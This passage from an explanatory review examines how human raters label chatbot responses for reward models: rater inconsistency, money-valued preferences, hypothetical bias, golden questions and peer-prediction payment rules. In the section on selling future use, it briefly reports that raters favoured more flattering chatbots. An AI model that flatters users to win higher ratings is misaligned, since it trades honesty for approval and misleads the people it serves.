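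The 18.6% figure is also unclear. In the detailed analysis, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and called a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The total of 28 is about 18.6% if the dataset contains 150 requests. In that case, dropping the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts. Dropping the more consistent half also changed verdicts, so the choice of raters clearly matters for borderline requests, but these changes are weak evidence that the more consistent half is more trustworthy.

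Inconsistency under this measure varies gradually from person to person rather than being confined to a few bad raters. Demographic, political and psychological characteristics barely predict it, so developers can't solve the problem by hiring a particular kind of person.

### Inattention and better statistics

Inattention is a simpler explanation for unstable scores. Ghafouri and colleagues respond by pointing to raters who passed attention checks. They also argue that inconsistency depends on wording and type of content, which carelessness alone wouldn't explain. The reactor pair supports their argument about wording. Their argument about content is more circular, because they had used the type of content to help classify the unstable scores.

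Another objection is that better statistical models could handle the problem. A reward model could estimate each rater's reliability and each item's difficulty instead of assuming that everyone makes the same kind of random error. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are possible but argue that they aren't enough, because the four types of answer need different treatment and inconsistent raters lean towards permissive verdicts, so their errors don't cancel out.

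The second reason isn't convincing, because a statistical model can also estimate how strict each rater is. The first is stronger, because if every rater sees the same wording, no model can estimate how they would have answered under another, however many labels it has. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated or reworded items would help, though they don't know how small it could be.

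### Do reward models inherit these effects?

Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and they leave open whether removing or down-weighting unstable labels would improve one. The experiments with rules and tweets show that changes in labels can affect the models trained on them, but those models classified images and short texts. The driving game involved learned rewards, but for routes instead of text.

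Reward models for chatbots respond to framing. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten publicly available reward models score every possible one-token answer to a question asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and these models have vocabularies of up to about 256,000 tokens. The scores distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones, but this pattern reversed when the researchers switched to a negatively worded question. They compare the reversal to framing effects in people.

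The resemblance doesn't show that raters' labels caused the effect. Developers build reward models from language models already trained on enormous amounts of human writing, and the effect could have come from that writing. Christian and colleagues tested finished models, so they couldn't separate the two sources. Training otherwise identical reward models on labels collected under different wordings would separate them.

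## Can raters say what a better response is worth in money?

Choices between lotteries could show how much the difference between two responses matters to a rater, but asking for a dollar value is simpler. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum asked raters how much they would pay to get the better of two responses instead of the worse, and trained a chatbot on the answers.

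### Identical labels, different favourites

Suppose a developer has to choose between two chatbots that differ on only three prompts. On a medical question, chatbot A is right and chatbot B makes a dangerous mistake. On the other two, both are correct, but B writes better. A rater who compares the responses one prompt at a time will record one win for A and two for B.

In Whitfill and Slocum's version of this example, correcting the medical error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, so A is much better than B. But someone who never asks a chatbot about medicine might value the correction at 1 and each improvement in style at 3. That person would prefer B, even though all three pairs would get the same labels under either set of values.

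It follows that no training method can find everyone's favourite chatbot from ordinal labels alone. The two people give identical labels, so a method that uses only those labels selects the same chatbot for both. Their favourites differ, so the selection is wrong for one of them. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the two people agree on every pair and disagree only about how much each pair matters.

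The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that training on ordinary labels usually picks the wrong chatbot. It also assumes that labels are free of error, but the mistakes in real labels carry some information about distances. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, argues that ordinary reward models learn preference strength in this way, and that neural networks extend what they learn to similar pairs. It also argues that if the learned distances were arbitrary, chatbots trained on them would probably perform badly.

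Whitfill and Slocum point out that correcting a typo and correcting dangerous medical advice would both win almost every comparison, so Bradley-Terry would assign them similar reward gaps. The two arguments are compatible, because learned gaps can be far from arbitrary without measuring how much is at stake.

Training improves chatbots on some prompts at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a chatbot to raters' choices without a separate reward model. The chatbot's fit to the choices improved overall but worsened on 27% of the comparisons.

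### Training on stated amounts

To use money values, the developer changes the penalty that the reward model tries to reduce. Let w be the amount a rater would pay to move from the worse response to the better one. The penalty for that pair is

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

Suppose two pairs of responses each currently have a reward gap of 1. In one pair, the better response corrects a medical error, which a rater values at $6. In the other, it has a smoother sentence, which the rater values at $0.50. The squared-error penalties are 25 and 0.25, and training pushes the medical gap up ten times as hard as it pushes the style gap down. Under Bradley-Terry, each pair would count as one win and get the same push.

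Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough accurate values, choosing the chatbot with the highest average reward always selects the one people most prefer. The proof assumes that money has a constant value to the rater, so that one improvement worth $5 matters as much as five worth $1. This is reasonable for small sums but less so for the answers that matter most, because someone with $200 in the bank can't offer more than $200 for a warning that would prevent liver failure.

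Raters also use the dollar scale differently, so the researchers divided each rater's values by their standard deviation. If one rater gives values of $1, $2 and $9 and another gives $10, $20 and $90, both end up with the same numbers. This doesn't matter for a single rater, since the unit of utility is arbitrary. But a developer who pools several raters' adjusted values is assuming that they all care equally about the quality of responses. The second rater might be richer or might care more, and the adjustment treats both cases the same way.

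### Five raters and 25,000 judgements

The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains more than 25,000 judgements of responses to prompts from two public collections. The five raters included undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience. Only one rater judged each pair used in training. The raters reported that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing a response. Some of the values aren't dollar amounts, because the researchers also tried asking raters to value each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

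A high and a low value, drawn at random from the dataset, look sensible. One rater valued a proper explanation of data structures at 6.34 more than a spreadsheet error message. The value was 0.13 for a pair in which both responses explained "nuclear family" correctly but one was more formal and informative.

Models trained on the money values also predicted held-out values better, with a squared error 56% lower than that of models trained on choices. This is good evidence that the values aren't just noise, but weaker evidence that Bradley-Terry measures importance badly, because only the first set of models was trained to predict money. Bradley-Terry makes an assumption about raters' errors on a given pair, but it doesn't require the gaps across thousands of different pairs to follow any particular curve. Whitfill and Slocum think it does, so they also object that the values don't follow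 a bell-like logistic curve.

The most direct test used pairs of chatbots that differed on three prompts, few enough for a rater to judge each chatbot as a whole. Raters chose between the responses to each prompt, stated money values, and then said which chatbot they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on money values favoured the preferred chatbot 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on choices.

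The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. Money values gave an acceptable answer in 44 of these and choices in 16, with either answer counted as acceptable in the 12 cases where the rater liked both chatbots equally. In the other 36, money values were right 32 times and choices 4 times. Money values clearly did better, but the test favours them in two ways. A rater who has just valued one improvement at $9 and two others at $1 each can add up these values to reach an overall verdict, and may want the verdict to be consistent with them. The researchers had also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which tends to inflate results.

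They then trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot in the ordinary way, once on the choices in CardinalPrefs and once on the money values. The AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important the difference between two responses was, and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on money values |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the response the rater preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
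| The same, weighted by stated money value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, for differences in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The results match the theory's prediction of gains on important differences and losses on style. But the gains are small, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for them. The Arena-Hard score rose by more than half, but this was only 2.1 percentage points. On unweighted pairs, both chatbots did barely better than chance. The results also depended heavily on how far training let the chatbot move from its starting point. With a looser limit, the method using money values scored 65% on unweighted pairs and the other method scored 50%. With a tighter limit, both scored 34%.

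Simulated labels produced a larger gain. When an existing reward model replaced the rater and supplied exact distances, the chatbot trained on distances earned 50% more reward than the one trained on choices. Its reward after 2,000 training steps was already higher than the other's after more than 14,000. Accurate distances would therefore be very useful, but it is unclear whether raters can supply them.

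### Bids for a better chatbot

Raters in CardinalPrefs never bought or sold a response. They earned about $15 an hour regardless of the values they stated, plus bonuses for accuracy, which the researchers measured by agreement. This bonus rewards raters for guessing what others will say. On a small set of shared items, the raters agreed about 67% of the time.

Two later studies presented the question as a purchase. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each participant held conversations on four topics with four unlabelled chatbots. The first was a generic model. The researchers trained the second on ratings pooled from all the PRISM participants, and the third on the same ratings with an adjustment for each participant's own. The fourth was a generic model with a written description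 of the participant in its instructions.

After each topic, participants ranked the chatbots, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, from $0 to $10. The instructions described a version of the random-price mechanism and explained why answering honestly was the best strategy. Participants also worked through two examples and saw the right answers, but they could continue even if they made a mistake.

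| Chatbot | Average rating, compared with generic model | Average weekly bid, compared with generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with an adjustment for each person | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Given a description of the person | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

Participants valued the personalised chatbot at a premium of 43 cents a week. The premium was only 10 cents lower for a chatbot trained on other people's tastes as well as the participant's, with no personal adjustment, and that difference was borderline statistically significant.

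In each row of the table, a rating point corresponds to 6 to 8 cents, so the relative differences between chatbots were, on average, nearly the same in bids as in ratings. This supports the idea that people can express strength of preference in money, but it also suggests that a plain 0–100 scale might have been enough. In principle, dollars are a clearer unit than rating points, but participants who don't expect to pay may treat dollars as just another set of points.

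For a given participant and topic, the highest bid and the highest rating went to the same chatbot 72.3% of the time. When Kirk and colleagues compared people's ratings with the same people's rankings of the same conversations, the top choice matched 68.8% of the time. The average rank correlation was 0.57, which means about 78% of pairs were in the same order, ignoring ties. Asking for bids instead of ratings therefore seems to change which chatbot comes first about as often as asking for rankings does.

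Bids and other stated preferences agreed much less with behaviour, at 30% to 39%. With four chatbots, unrelated measures would agree about 25% of the time. Behaviour here meant which chatbot a participant wrote to first after the opening responses and how much they wrote to each. People may write more to a chatbot they enjoy, or to one that keeps misunderstanding them. Neither measure required participants to give anything up, so the low agreement is weak evidence about whether the bids were honest.

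The bid amounts were less reliable than the differences between them. Participants bid about 50 cents less on average for each example in which they correctly worked out the price to pay, so some of the high bids probably came from people who misunderstood the rule. The 43-cent premium did not change when the researchers controlled for this. Reward modelling needs only the differences between bids, and a misunderstanding that inflates every bid by the same amount does not affect them.

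No one received a subscription. The researchers had promised access at cost price to anyone who bid enough, and told participants only at the debriefing that they couldn't provide it. Participants who believed the promise had a reason to bid honestly, so the bids may be closer to real ones than answers to an openly hypothetical question, although Kirk and colleagues call them hypothetical. A labelling company couldn't repeat this for long, because raters would notice that the promised trades never happened.

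Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, asked whether people would pay for attractive writing. The 117 participants, all in the United States, rated responses from four leading chatbots to three prompts. They then bid up to $15 from a notional bonus for premium access to the chatbot they chose. The average bid was $6.70. Each extra point for style on a seven-point scale was associated with a bid 52 cents higher, but this was far from statistically significant. Karim suggests that users treat good prose as a basic expectation and won't pay more for it.

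The data don't establish that. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −$0.76 to $1.79 per point, so it includes a sizeable premium. Ratings for clarity, tone and concision didn't predict bids either, and few people would conclude that users place no value on clarity. A more likely explanation is that each participant made only one bid, so the analysis compares different people. In *PRISM-X*, after allowing for the chatbot and topic, differences between people accounted for 62% of the remaining variation in bids, compared with 23% for ratings. Some people bid high for everything, which can hide any effect of quality unless the same person bids on several chatbots. Karim also asked participants to value access to their favourite, whereas the premium for style is the difference between that value and the value of a plainer alternative.

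The computer never carried out these bids either. Karim acknowledges that this makes the bids hypothetical or only weakly incentivised and could have hidden a real effect.

### Would raters pay what they say?

Whitfill and Slocum concede that real payments would be better but argue that stated and real values are usually similar. Economists call the gap between them hypothetical bias. They rely on Murphy, Allen and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), which combined 83 comparisons from 28 studies. Each study used the same method to obtain stated and real values.

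The median ratio of stated to real value was 1.35, which fits the claim fairly well. But the average was 2.60, raised by the ten largest ratios, which averaged 10.3. The other 73 averaged 1.54. Murphy and colleagues found no pattern that would identify the extreme cases in advance and warned against dismissing them as outliers.

More recent evidence on consumer products is more favourable to the defence. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 115 comparisons from 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by an average of 21%. For direct questions, its model predicts an overstatement of 9% for everyday products and 28% for specialty goods, which take a lot of effort to evaluate. Carefully comparing two medical answers seems closer to evaluating a specialty good, though neither review included chatbot responses.

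Exaggerated amounts harm reward modelling only when raters exaggerate some improvements more than others. If they doubled every amount, all the reward gaps would double and the same chatbot would still score highest. But Murphy and colleagues report that the bias grows with the amount, from almost nothing at a stated $10 to a factor of two at $32.50. Suppose raters would say $32.50 for a medical correction and $10 for each of two improvements in style. The correction then appears to be worth more than the two improvements together, $32.50 against $20. If the real values are $16.25 for the correction and $10 for each improvement, it is actually worth less, $16.25 against $20, and the developer trains the wrong chatbot.

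How likely this is depends on which review is right. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the overstatement rose by only 0.02% for each extra dollar of a product's real value, an increase not clearly distinguishable from zero. The reviews may conflict partly because the two teams measured value differently. Murphy and colleagues sorted products by stated value, so an answer that was too high by mistake counted as both large and exaggerated. But developers have the same problem, because they see only stated values.

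The evidence is also limited for small amounts, which is what most improvements to a chatbot response would be worth. Murphy and colleagues dropped stated values below $1 from their main analysis for technical reasons. Their simplest model predicts that people who say $7.18 would actually pay $3.89, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that answers of around $10 are almost unbiased.

Both reviews compare averages for whole products. A stated average can be close to the real one even if individuals are far off in both directions. So the claim that stated and real values are similar is a reasonable rule of thumb about averages for everyday goods. But each pair in CardinalPrefs has only one rater, and the claim doesn't show that a single rater's unpaid figure is a good measure of how much one response improves on another.

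### Charging for a response

Researchers have already had people bid real money for AI tools. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid part of a fixed sum for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 if they succeeded. The random-price mechanism decided who paid and took part. A risk-neutral participant who bids 25 cents must expect to succeed at least half the time. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) deducted the payments from bonuses participants earned later in the study. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) used the same kind of bid for an AI recommendation service and for a label identifying AI systems with poor data security.

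Individual responses are harder to sell than tools, because a rater has to read both responses to know which is better, and by then has no reason to pay for either. One solution is to sell future use. Raters could try two chatbots on questions from their own lives, then receive a free week of the one they like less. They would state the most they would pay to swap it for the other, using money given to them on top of their wages, and a randomly drawn price would decide whether they got the swap.

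This would measure a difference between chatbots, which ordinary labels can miss, according to the insufficiency theorem. Participants could bid again at the end of the week to show whether they still valued what had first appealed to them. *PRISM-X* found that people gave higher ratings to more flattering chatbots, even after allowing for the length of the responses. Flattery could also raise a bid made straight after a short conversation, and the bidding would not correct for it.

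The incentive would still be modest. If prices ran from $0 to $5, misstating the value by $1 would cost a participant 10 cents on average. Each person would also produce only one or two figures a week, far too few to train a reward model. The bids would be more useful for checking hypothetical values, which are cheaper to collect. A developer could ask the same people for hypothetical values beforehand, then test whether these predicted their bids and whether large differences shrank more than small ones when real money was involved.

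### Whose money, and for whose answer?

Participants in this design pay for help with their own questions, but raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. Whitfill and Slocum told their raters to state the most they would be happy to spend to get the preferred response. A rater without a headache could honestly answer zero for a stranger's question about paracetamol, even if the worse response could kill the stranger.

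The raters presumably imagined themselves in the user's place, which is easy when nothing is at stake. Raters who had to pay real money for an answer to someone else's question would have good reason to bid only what the answer was worth to them, rather than what it was worth to the user. The developer could instead send the better response to the user whenever the rater paid for it, but the bid would then depend on the rater's generosity as well as on how much the answer would help.

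Whitfill and Slocum set out to recover the developer's utility, not the rater's or the user's, so they don't have to combine different people's values. On that reading, the rater should estimate what the improvement is worth to the developer, as in Coyne's extension model, and the rater's own willingness to pay is irrelevant. If the aim is to serve users, the developer could collect real bids from some users on their own questions and ask raters to predict them. The raters would then be reporting beliefs, which the developer could check against the bids.

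Users' bids would still give more weight to people with more to spend. Someone on a high income may offer $5 to avoid a minor annoyance, while someone on a low income offers $1 to avoid a serious mistake. Dividing each person's bids by their standard deviation would reduce this imbalance, but it would also give someone who barely cares about the responses the same influence as someone whose health depends on them.

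## How can raters be paid for honest comparisons when there is no answer key?

Developers could also pay raters for honest comparisons without selling them anything, but nobody can look up which of two responses a rater really prefers. One solution is to mix in golden questions, whose answers the developer already knows, and pay raters for getting those right. Another, called peer prediction, is to pay each rater according to what other raters report.

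### A bonus for passing hidden questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse a simple contract in which a rater labels a batch of pairs that includes some golden questions. The company estimates from those answers how carefully the rater worked, and pays a bonus on top of the base wage if the estimate is high enough.

In one version of their model, the rater reads some pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Suppose careful reading always gives the right answer to a golden question. A rater who reads 80% of the pairs will then get 90% of the golden questions right, because half of the coin flips are correct by luck. If the pass mark is 80%, the chances of earning the bonus are:

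| Share of pairs read carefully | Test with 20 golden questions | Test with 100 golden questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 83% | 93% |
| 60% | 63% | 56% |
| None | 0.6% | Almost 0% |

The longer test is more accurate, but it also makes skipping a fifth of the reading safer. Raters who find reading tiring will cut back until they are only just likely to pass. The company can raise the pass mark, but then some raters who work as carefully as the company wants will fail by chance.

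If raters never adjusted their effort, the chance that a rater working at the desired level misses the bonus through bad luck would fall exponentially as the company added golden questions. Liu and colleagues prove that when raters do adjust their effort, this chance falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. If the chance is 10% with 25 questions, exponential decline would reduce it to 0.01% with 100 questions, but the slower formula reduces it only to about 4%. The slower decline costs the company money because raters who dislike risk want higher pay if they could lose a bonus by chance.

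The company could instead pay a small amount for each correct golden answer. A companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), proves that the company's loss from being unable to observe effort then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that no contract can improve on this rate. But the company has less control over how much effort raters make.

### Choosing the golden questions

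Golden questions need answers that are nearly certain. If careful raters would split evenly on a pair, a "wrong" answer isn't evidence of carelessness. The questions also need to look ordinary, or raters will read only those carefully and click through the rest. Liu and colleagues recommend a few dozen to a hundred, because raters can more easily identify a small set and share the answers.

To find suitable pairs cheaply, they run the whole batch of pairs through an existing reward model and keep those on which it is most confident. They tested this on six preference datasets, one of which has labels from GPT-4 rather than people. Among the 10% of pairs the reward model was most confident about, it matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on most of the datasets.

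They then recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for paid research, to choose the safer response in nine pairs. Seven pairs were ordinary and two were golden questions. For half the participants, the golden questions looked like any other pair. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half their base pay by getting both golden questions right.

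| Golden questions | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, people who passed | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Included an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking questions are better at identifying careful raters. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The two gaps differ by about 4 points, while a single answer changes a person's accuracy by 14 points. They also give no margins of error. The experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because both groups were offered it.

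A more basic problem with using a reward model to choose golden questions is that it pays raters to agree with that model. If the model is confidently wrong about some pairs with long, polished answers, and those pairs become golden questions, raters have to repeat its mistakes to keep their bonus. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts could check the candidate questions, which should remove the obvious mistakes. But when raters are meant to represent the public, a reward model's confidence is no reason to treat an answer as correct.

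Even good golden questions test raters only on easy pairs. The companion paper considers checking ordinary pairs against an expert's labels instead. It finds that for three of four datasets, even an ideal test would need between 100 and 500 pairs per rater to distinguish careful raters from sloppy ones reasonably well. So many are needed because sloppiness lowers agreement with the expert only slightly. For example, a careful rater and an expert who each choose the better response 73% of the time agree on 61% of pairs. If the rater flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs, agreement falls only to 58%.

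Liu and colleagues therefore propose showing raters some pairs again, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. If careful raters give the same answer 95% of the time, someone who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs will do so only 86% of the time, a difference that is much easier to detect. But careful raters with weak preferences also contradict themselves, so on close pairs this may work no better than asking an expert. A bonus for consistency would also reward anyone who always chose the longer response without reading either.

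### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction is a way to pay raters without known answers. Drazen Prelec published an influential version in 2004 called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. They earn more both for an accurate prediction and for giving an answer that is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose 60% of raters choose response A, but everyone predicted 50%. Raters who chose A earn log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18 points, and raters who chose B earn log(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who prefers A will usually predict a higher share for A than the rest of the group does, and so will expect A's actual share to exceed the group's prediction. However, *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*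 (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) points out that the proof requires an infinite number of participants.

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published a method that asks raters only for their answers, but requires the developer to know in advance how one rater's opinion relates to another's. Suppose a second rater has a 40% chance of finding a response harmful when the first does, and a 10% chance when the first finds it harmless. Paying a fixed sum for agreement would then encourage lying, because a rater who found the response harmful would match the other rater 60% of the time by calling it harmless, but only 40% of the time by telling the truth.

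Miller and colleagues' method instead turns each label into a prediction of another rater's label and pays for the prediction's accuracy, using a scoring rule like those used to elicit beliefs. For example, "harmful" becomes a prediction that the other rater has a 40% chance of saying "harmful", and "harmless" becomes a prediction of 10%. One such rule pays 1 − 2 × (outcome − prediction)² points, where the outcome is 1 if the other rater says "harmful" and 0 otherwise. A rater who finds the response harmful then earns 0.52 points on average by saying so and 0.34 by calling it harmless. A rater who finds it harmless also earns more on average by saying so.

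This holds only if the other raters are honest. Raters can label everything "harmless" without reading it, and if they all do, each earns 0.98 points every time, compared with an average of 0.78 when everyone is honest. This is an equilibrium because no rater gains by being the only one to change. Kong and colleagues show how to redesign the payments for questions with two possible answers so that honesty earns more than any other equilibrium.

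Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found another solution in 2013, and *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended it. A rater gains a point when their answer matches another rater's answer to the same item, and loses a point when their answer to one item matches another rater's answer to a different item. Raters who always give the same answer gain and lose equally, so they earn nothing on average.

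### A rule for comparisons

Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof assumes that the items are unrelated and look alike before anyone reads them. Comparisons of several responses to the same prompt are related, because if A beats B and B beats C, A will probably beat C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this relationship to design a payment rule.

Suppose Ana compares responses A and B, Ben compares C and B, and Carla compares C and A. Each answers "first" or "second" to show which response they prefer. The rule pays Ana for giving the same answer as Ben and charges her for giving the same answer as Carla. If Ana prefers A to B, that is some evidence that A is good and B is poor. Ben will therefore probably prefer C to B and answer "first", like Ana, while Carla will probably prefer A to C and answer "second".

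If each "first" counts as +1 and each "second" as −1, Ana's payment is

Ana × Ben − Ana × Carla

which can be −2, 0 or 2 points. On average, it equals twice the difference between her chance of agreeing with Ben and her chance of agreeing with Carla. Suppose these chances are 0.6 and 0.4 when everyone is honest.

| What happens | Chance of agreeing with Ben | Chance of agreeing with Carla | Ana's average payment |
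|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Ana lies and the others are honest | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Everyone always says "first" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium under this rule, and that no other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays more. If everyone reversed every answer, they would earn the same as honest raters. They also prove that this rule is essentially the only one that encourages honesty whenever a rater is more likely to agree with someone in Ben's position than with someone in Carla's. The developer could add 2 points to every payment so that nobody owes money.

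The proof assumes that preferences are strongly transitive. For example, if 70% of people prefer A to C and 60% prefer C to B, more than 70% must prefer A to B. It also assumes that any rater is as likely as any other to prefer A. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable when raters judge the quality of chatbot responses, but acknowledge that it can fail when opinions are polarised.

Suppose 60% of raters rank all responses from warmest to bluntest, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. Honest raters in the majority earn an average of 0.13 points per comparison, while those in the minority lose 0.13. Raters in the minority would earn more by reporting the majority's preferences, so a developer who wanted to represent the public would be paying them to hide their disagreement.

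The model also assumes that raters care only about their pay and that reading takes no effort. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers raters who also want influence over the finished model. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan account for the effort of reading. They propose a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which is meant, roughly, to prevent equilibria in which nobody reads the responses, make honest reporting an equilibrium and make effort worthwhile. They write only that they "hope to prove" it can meet these goals.

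### Tests on people's sushi rankings

Chen and colleagues tested their rule on an existing dataset in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. For each person, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other people at random, calculated what the rule would have paid, and averaged the result over 100 draws. The average payment was 0.138 points, and 78.5% of people had a positive average. When they replaced everyone's answers with coin flips in a subgroup of 249 people, only about half had a positive average. Randomizing only one person's answers also lowered that person's pay.

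The rule worked even though the data didn't fully meet its assumptions. The majority's preferences were transitive for every set of three kinds of sushi, but strongly transitive for only 77% of them. The average payment was low, however, compared with the 2/3 of a point it would have been if everyone had ranked the sushi identically.

Chance can easily outweigh such a small average payment. Even if all 5,000 people had the same expected payment, bad luck would leave about one in six with a total of zero or less after 100 comparisons. A typical person would need almost 400 comparisons to have a 97.5% chance of a total above zero. An honest rater who earns less than a colleague clicking at random might reasonably conclude that honest answers don't earn more.

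Other peer prediction rules have similar problems. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, tested several of them on simulated and real data from students grading one another's work. The payments mostly failed to reflect how good each student's grading was, and the rules whose payments reflected it best were the easiest to exploit. Adding a statistical model of the graders made some of the rules better at measuring grading quality and harder to exploit.

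Nobody in the sushi dataset was paid under Chen and colleagues' rule, so the test shows what honest people would have earned but not whether the payments would make people honest. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022), by the same three researchers, proves that under a related rule for questions with two answers, participants who adjust their strategy according to their earnings can end up reporting truthfully. Raters might therefore not need to understand the payment formula, but they would need to learn from their earnings, which takes a long time when luck affects each payment so much.

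### When everyone prefers the longer response

Raters can also agree for reasons that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose all raters pick the longer response without reading either, and length is unrelated to quality. Chen and colleagues don't discuss this case, but their formula gives Ana's payment. Three responses have six possible orders of length, all equally likely. Ana earns 2 points in the two orders where C is between A and B in length, because she then agrees with Ben and disagrees with Carla. She earns nothing in the other four, so her average payment is 2/3 of a point.

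Careful raters would earn much less. If each picks the better response 73% of the time, the average payment is 0.14 points, about the same as in the sushi data. One careful rater among colleagues who all choose by length would earn nothing on average, because the careful rater's answers would be unrelated to the others'.

This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' proof, because raters in their model have only their honest opinion of the pair to report. Real raters can also see how long the responses are. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is general. It affects any payment rule that uses only people's reports and doesn't require the designer to know in advance how opinions are distributed. Under any such rule, there are situations in which people earn more by coordinating on an easy cue, such as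 an essay's length or number of grammatical errors, than by judging carefully. This happens because agreement on the cue looks the same in the reports as agreement on the quality that the designer wants to measure.

The rule can reward a shared bias even when raters are careful and honest. If a question's wording makes everyone look for harm, they may sincerely agree that the more cautious response is better, and the rule will reward them for it. If they all follow suggestions from the same AI, they will earn 2/3 of a point as long as the suggestions form a consistent ranking. But always choosing the response that appears first would earn nothing, because that habit doesn't favour any particular response.

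Gao and colleagues recommend comparing a random sample of reports with those of trusted evaluators, such as teaching assistants in a large course. People earn a bonus for matching the trusted report if there is one, and a fixed payment if there isn't. Suppose reading a pair takes effort that a rater values at 10 cents, and raises the chance of matching the trusted label from 50% to 75%. If a match earns $2, reading adds 50 cents to the rater's expected pay on a checked pair, so it is worthwhile if the developer checks more than one pair in five.

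Gao and colleagues prove that, under the peer prediction rules they examined, using peer prediction for the unchecked pairs requires more checks than paying a fixed amount for them. Payments for agreement give raters a reason to coordinate on length, which the checks then have to outweigh.

Using trusted evaluators has the same problem as using golden questions, since someone has to decide whose judgement to trust. If the evaluators also favour long responses, raters will earn more by doing the same.

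### Do these payments make people more honest?

Experiments with real participants have produced mixed results. Kong and colleagues describe a 2014 Mechanical Turk study that paid some participants by a peer prediction rule and others a flat fee. Those paid the flat fee told the truth more often. According to Gao and colleagues, participants in that study colluded on answers that revealed nothing about what they had seen.

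This result may not apply to raters, for reasons that Kong and colleagues point out. Participants only had to report something they had just seen, so payment had little room to increase their effort. They also knew the payoffs but weren't told why honesty would pay if everyone else was honest. The result resembles Danz and colleagues' finding that payoff details made students less accurate.

Rewards have worked better when the task was harder. Burrell and Schoenebeck describe an experiment at the Swiss university EPFL in which students marked one another's quizzes for extra credit. Students rewarded under a version of the peer truth serum marked more accurately than those rewarded in simpler ways. Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen reported in 2011 that workers on Mechanical Turk answered questions about a website more accurately when their pay depended on how their answers compared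 with other people's.

Truth serum may also encourage people to admit embarrassing facts. In a 2012 survey by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec, psychologists admitted to questionable research practices more often when told that honest answers would increase a donation to charity. The researchers couldn't check individual admissions, so they had to assume that more admissions meant more honesty. Respondents may also have reacted to the promise of a larger donation rather than to the scoring formula.

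Shnayder and colleagues say that experiments disagree about whether people coordinate on uninformative answers in practice. Participants in a study they cite by Boi Faltings and colleagues didn't seem to do so. But those participants had many possible answers to choose from, which makes coordination harder than it is for raters who only choose between two responses.

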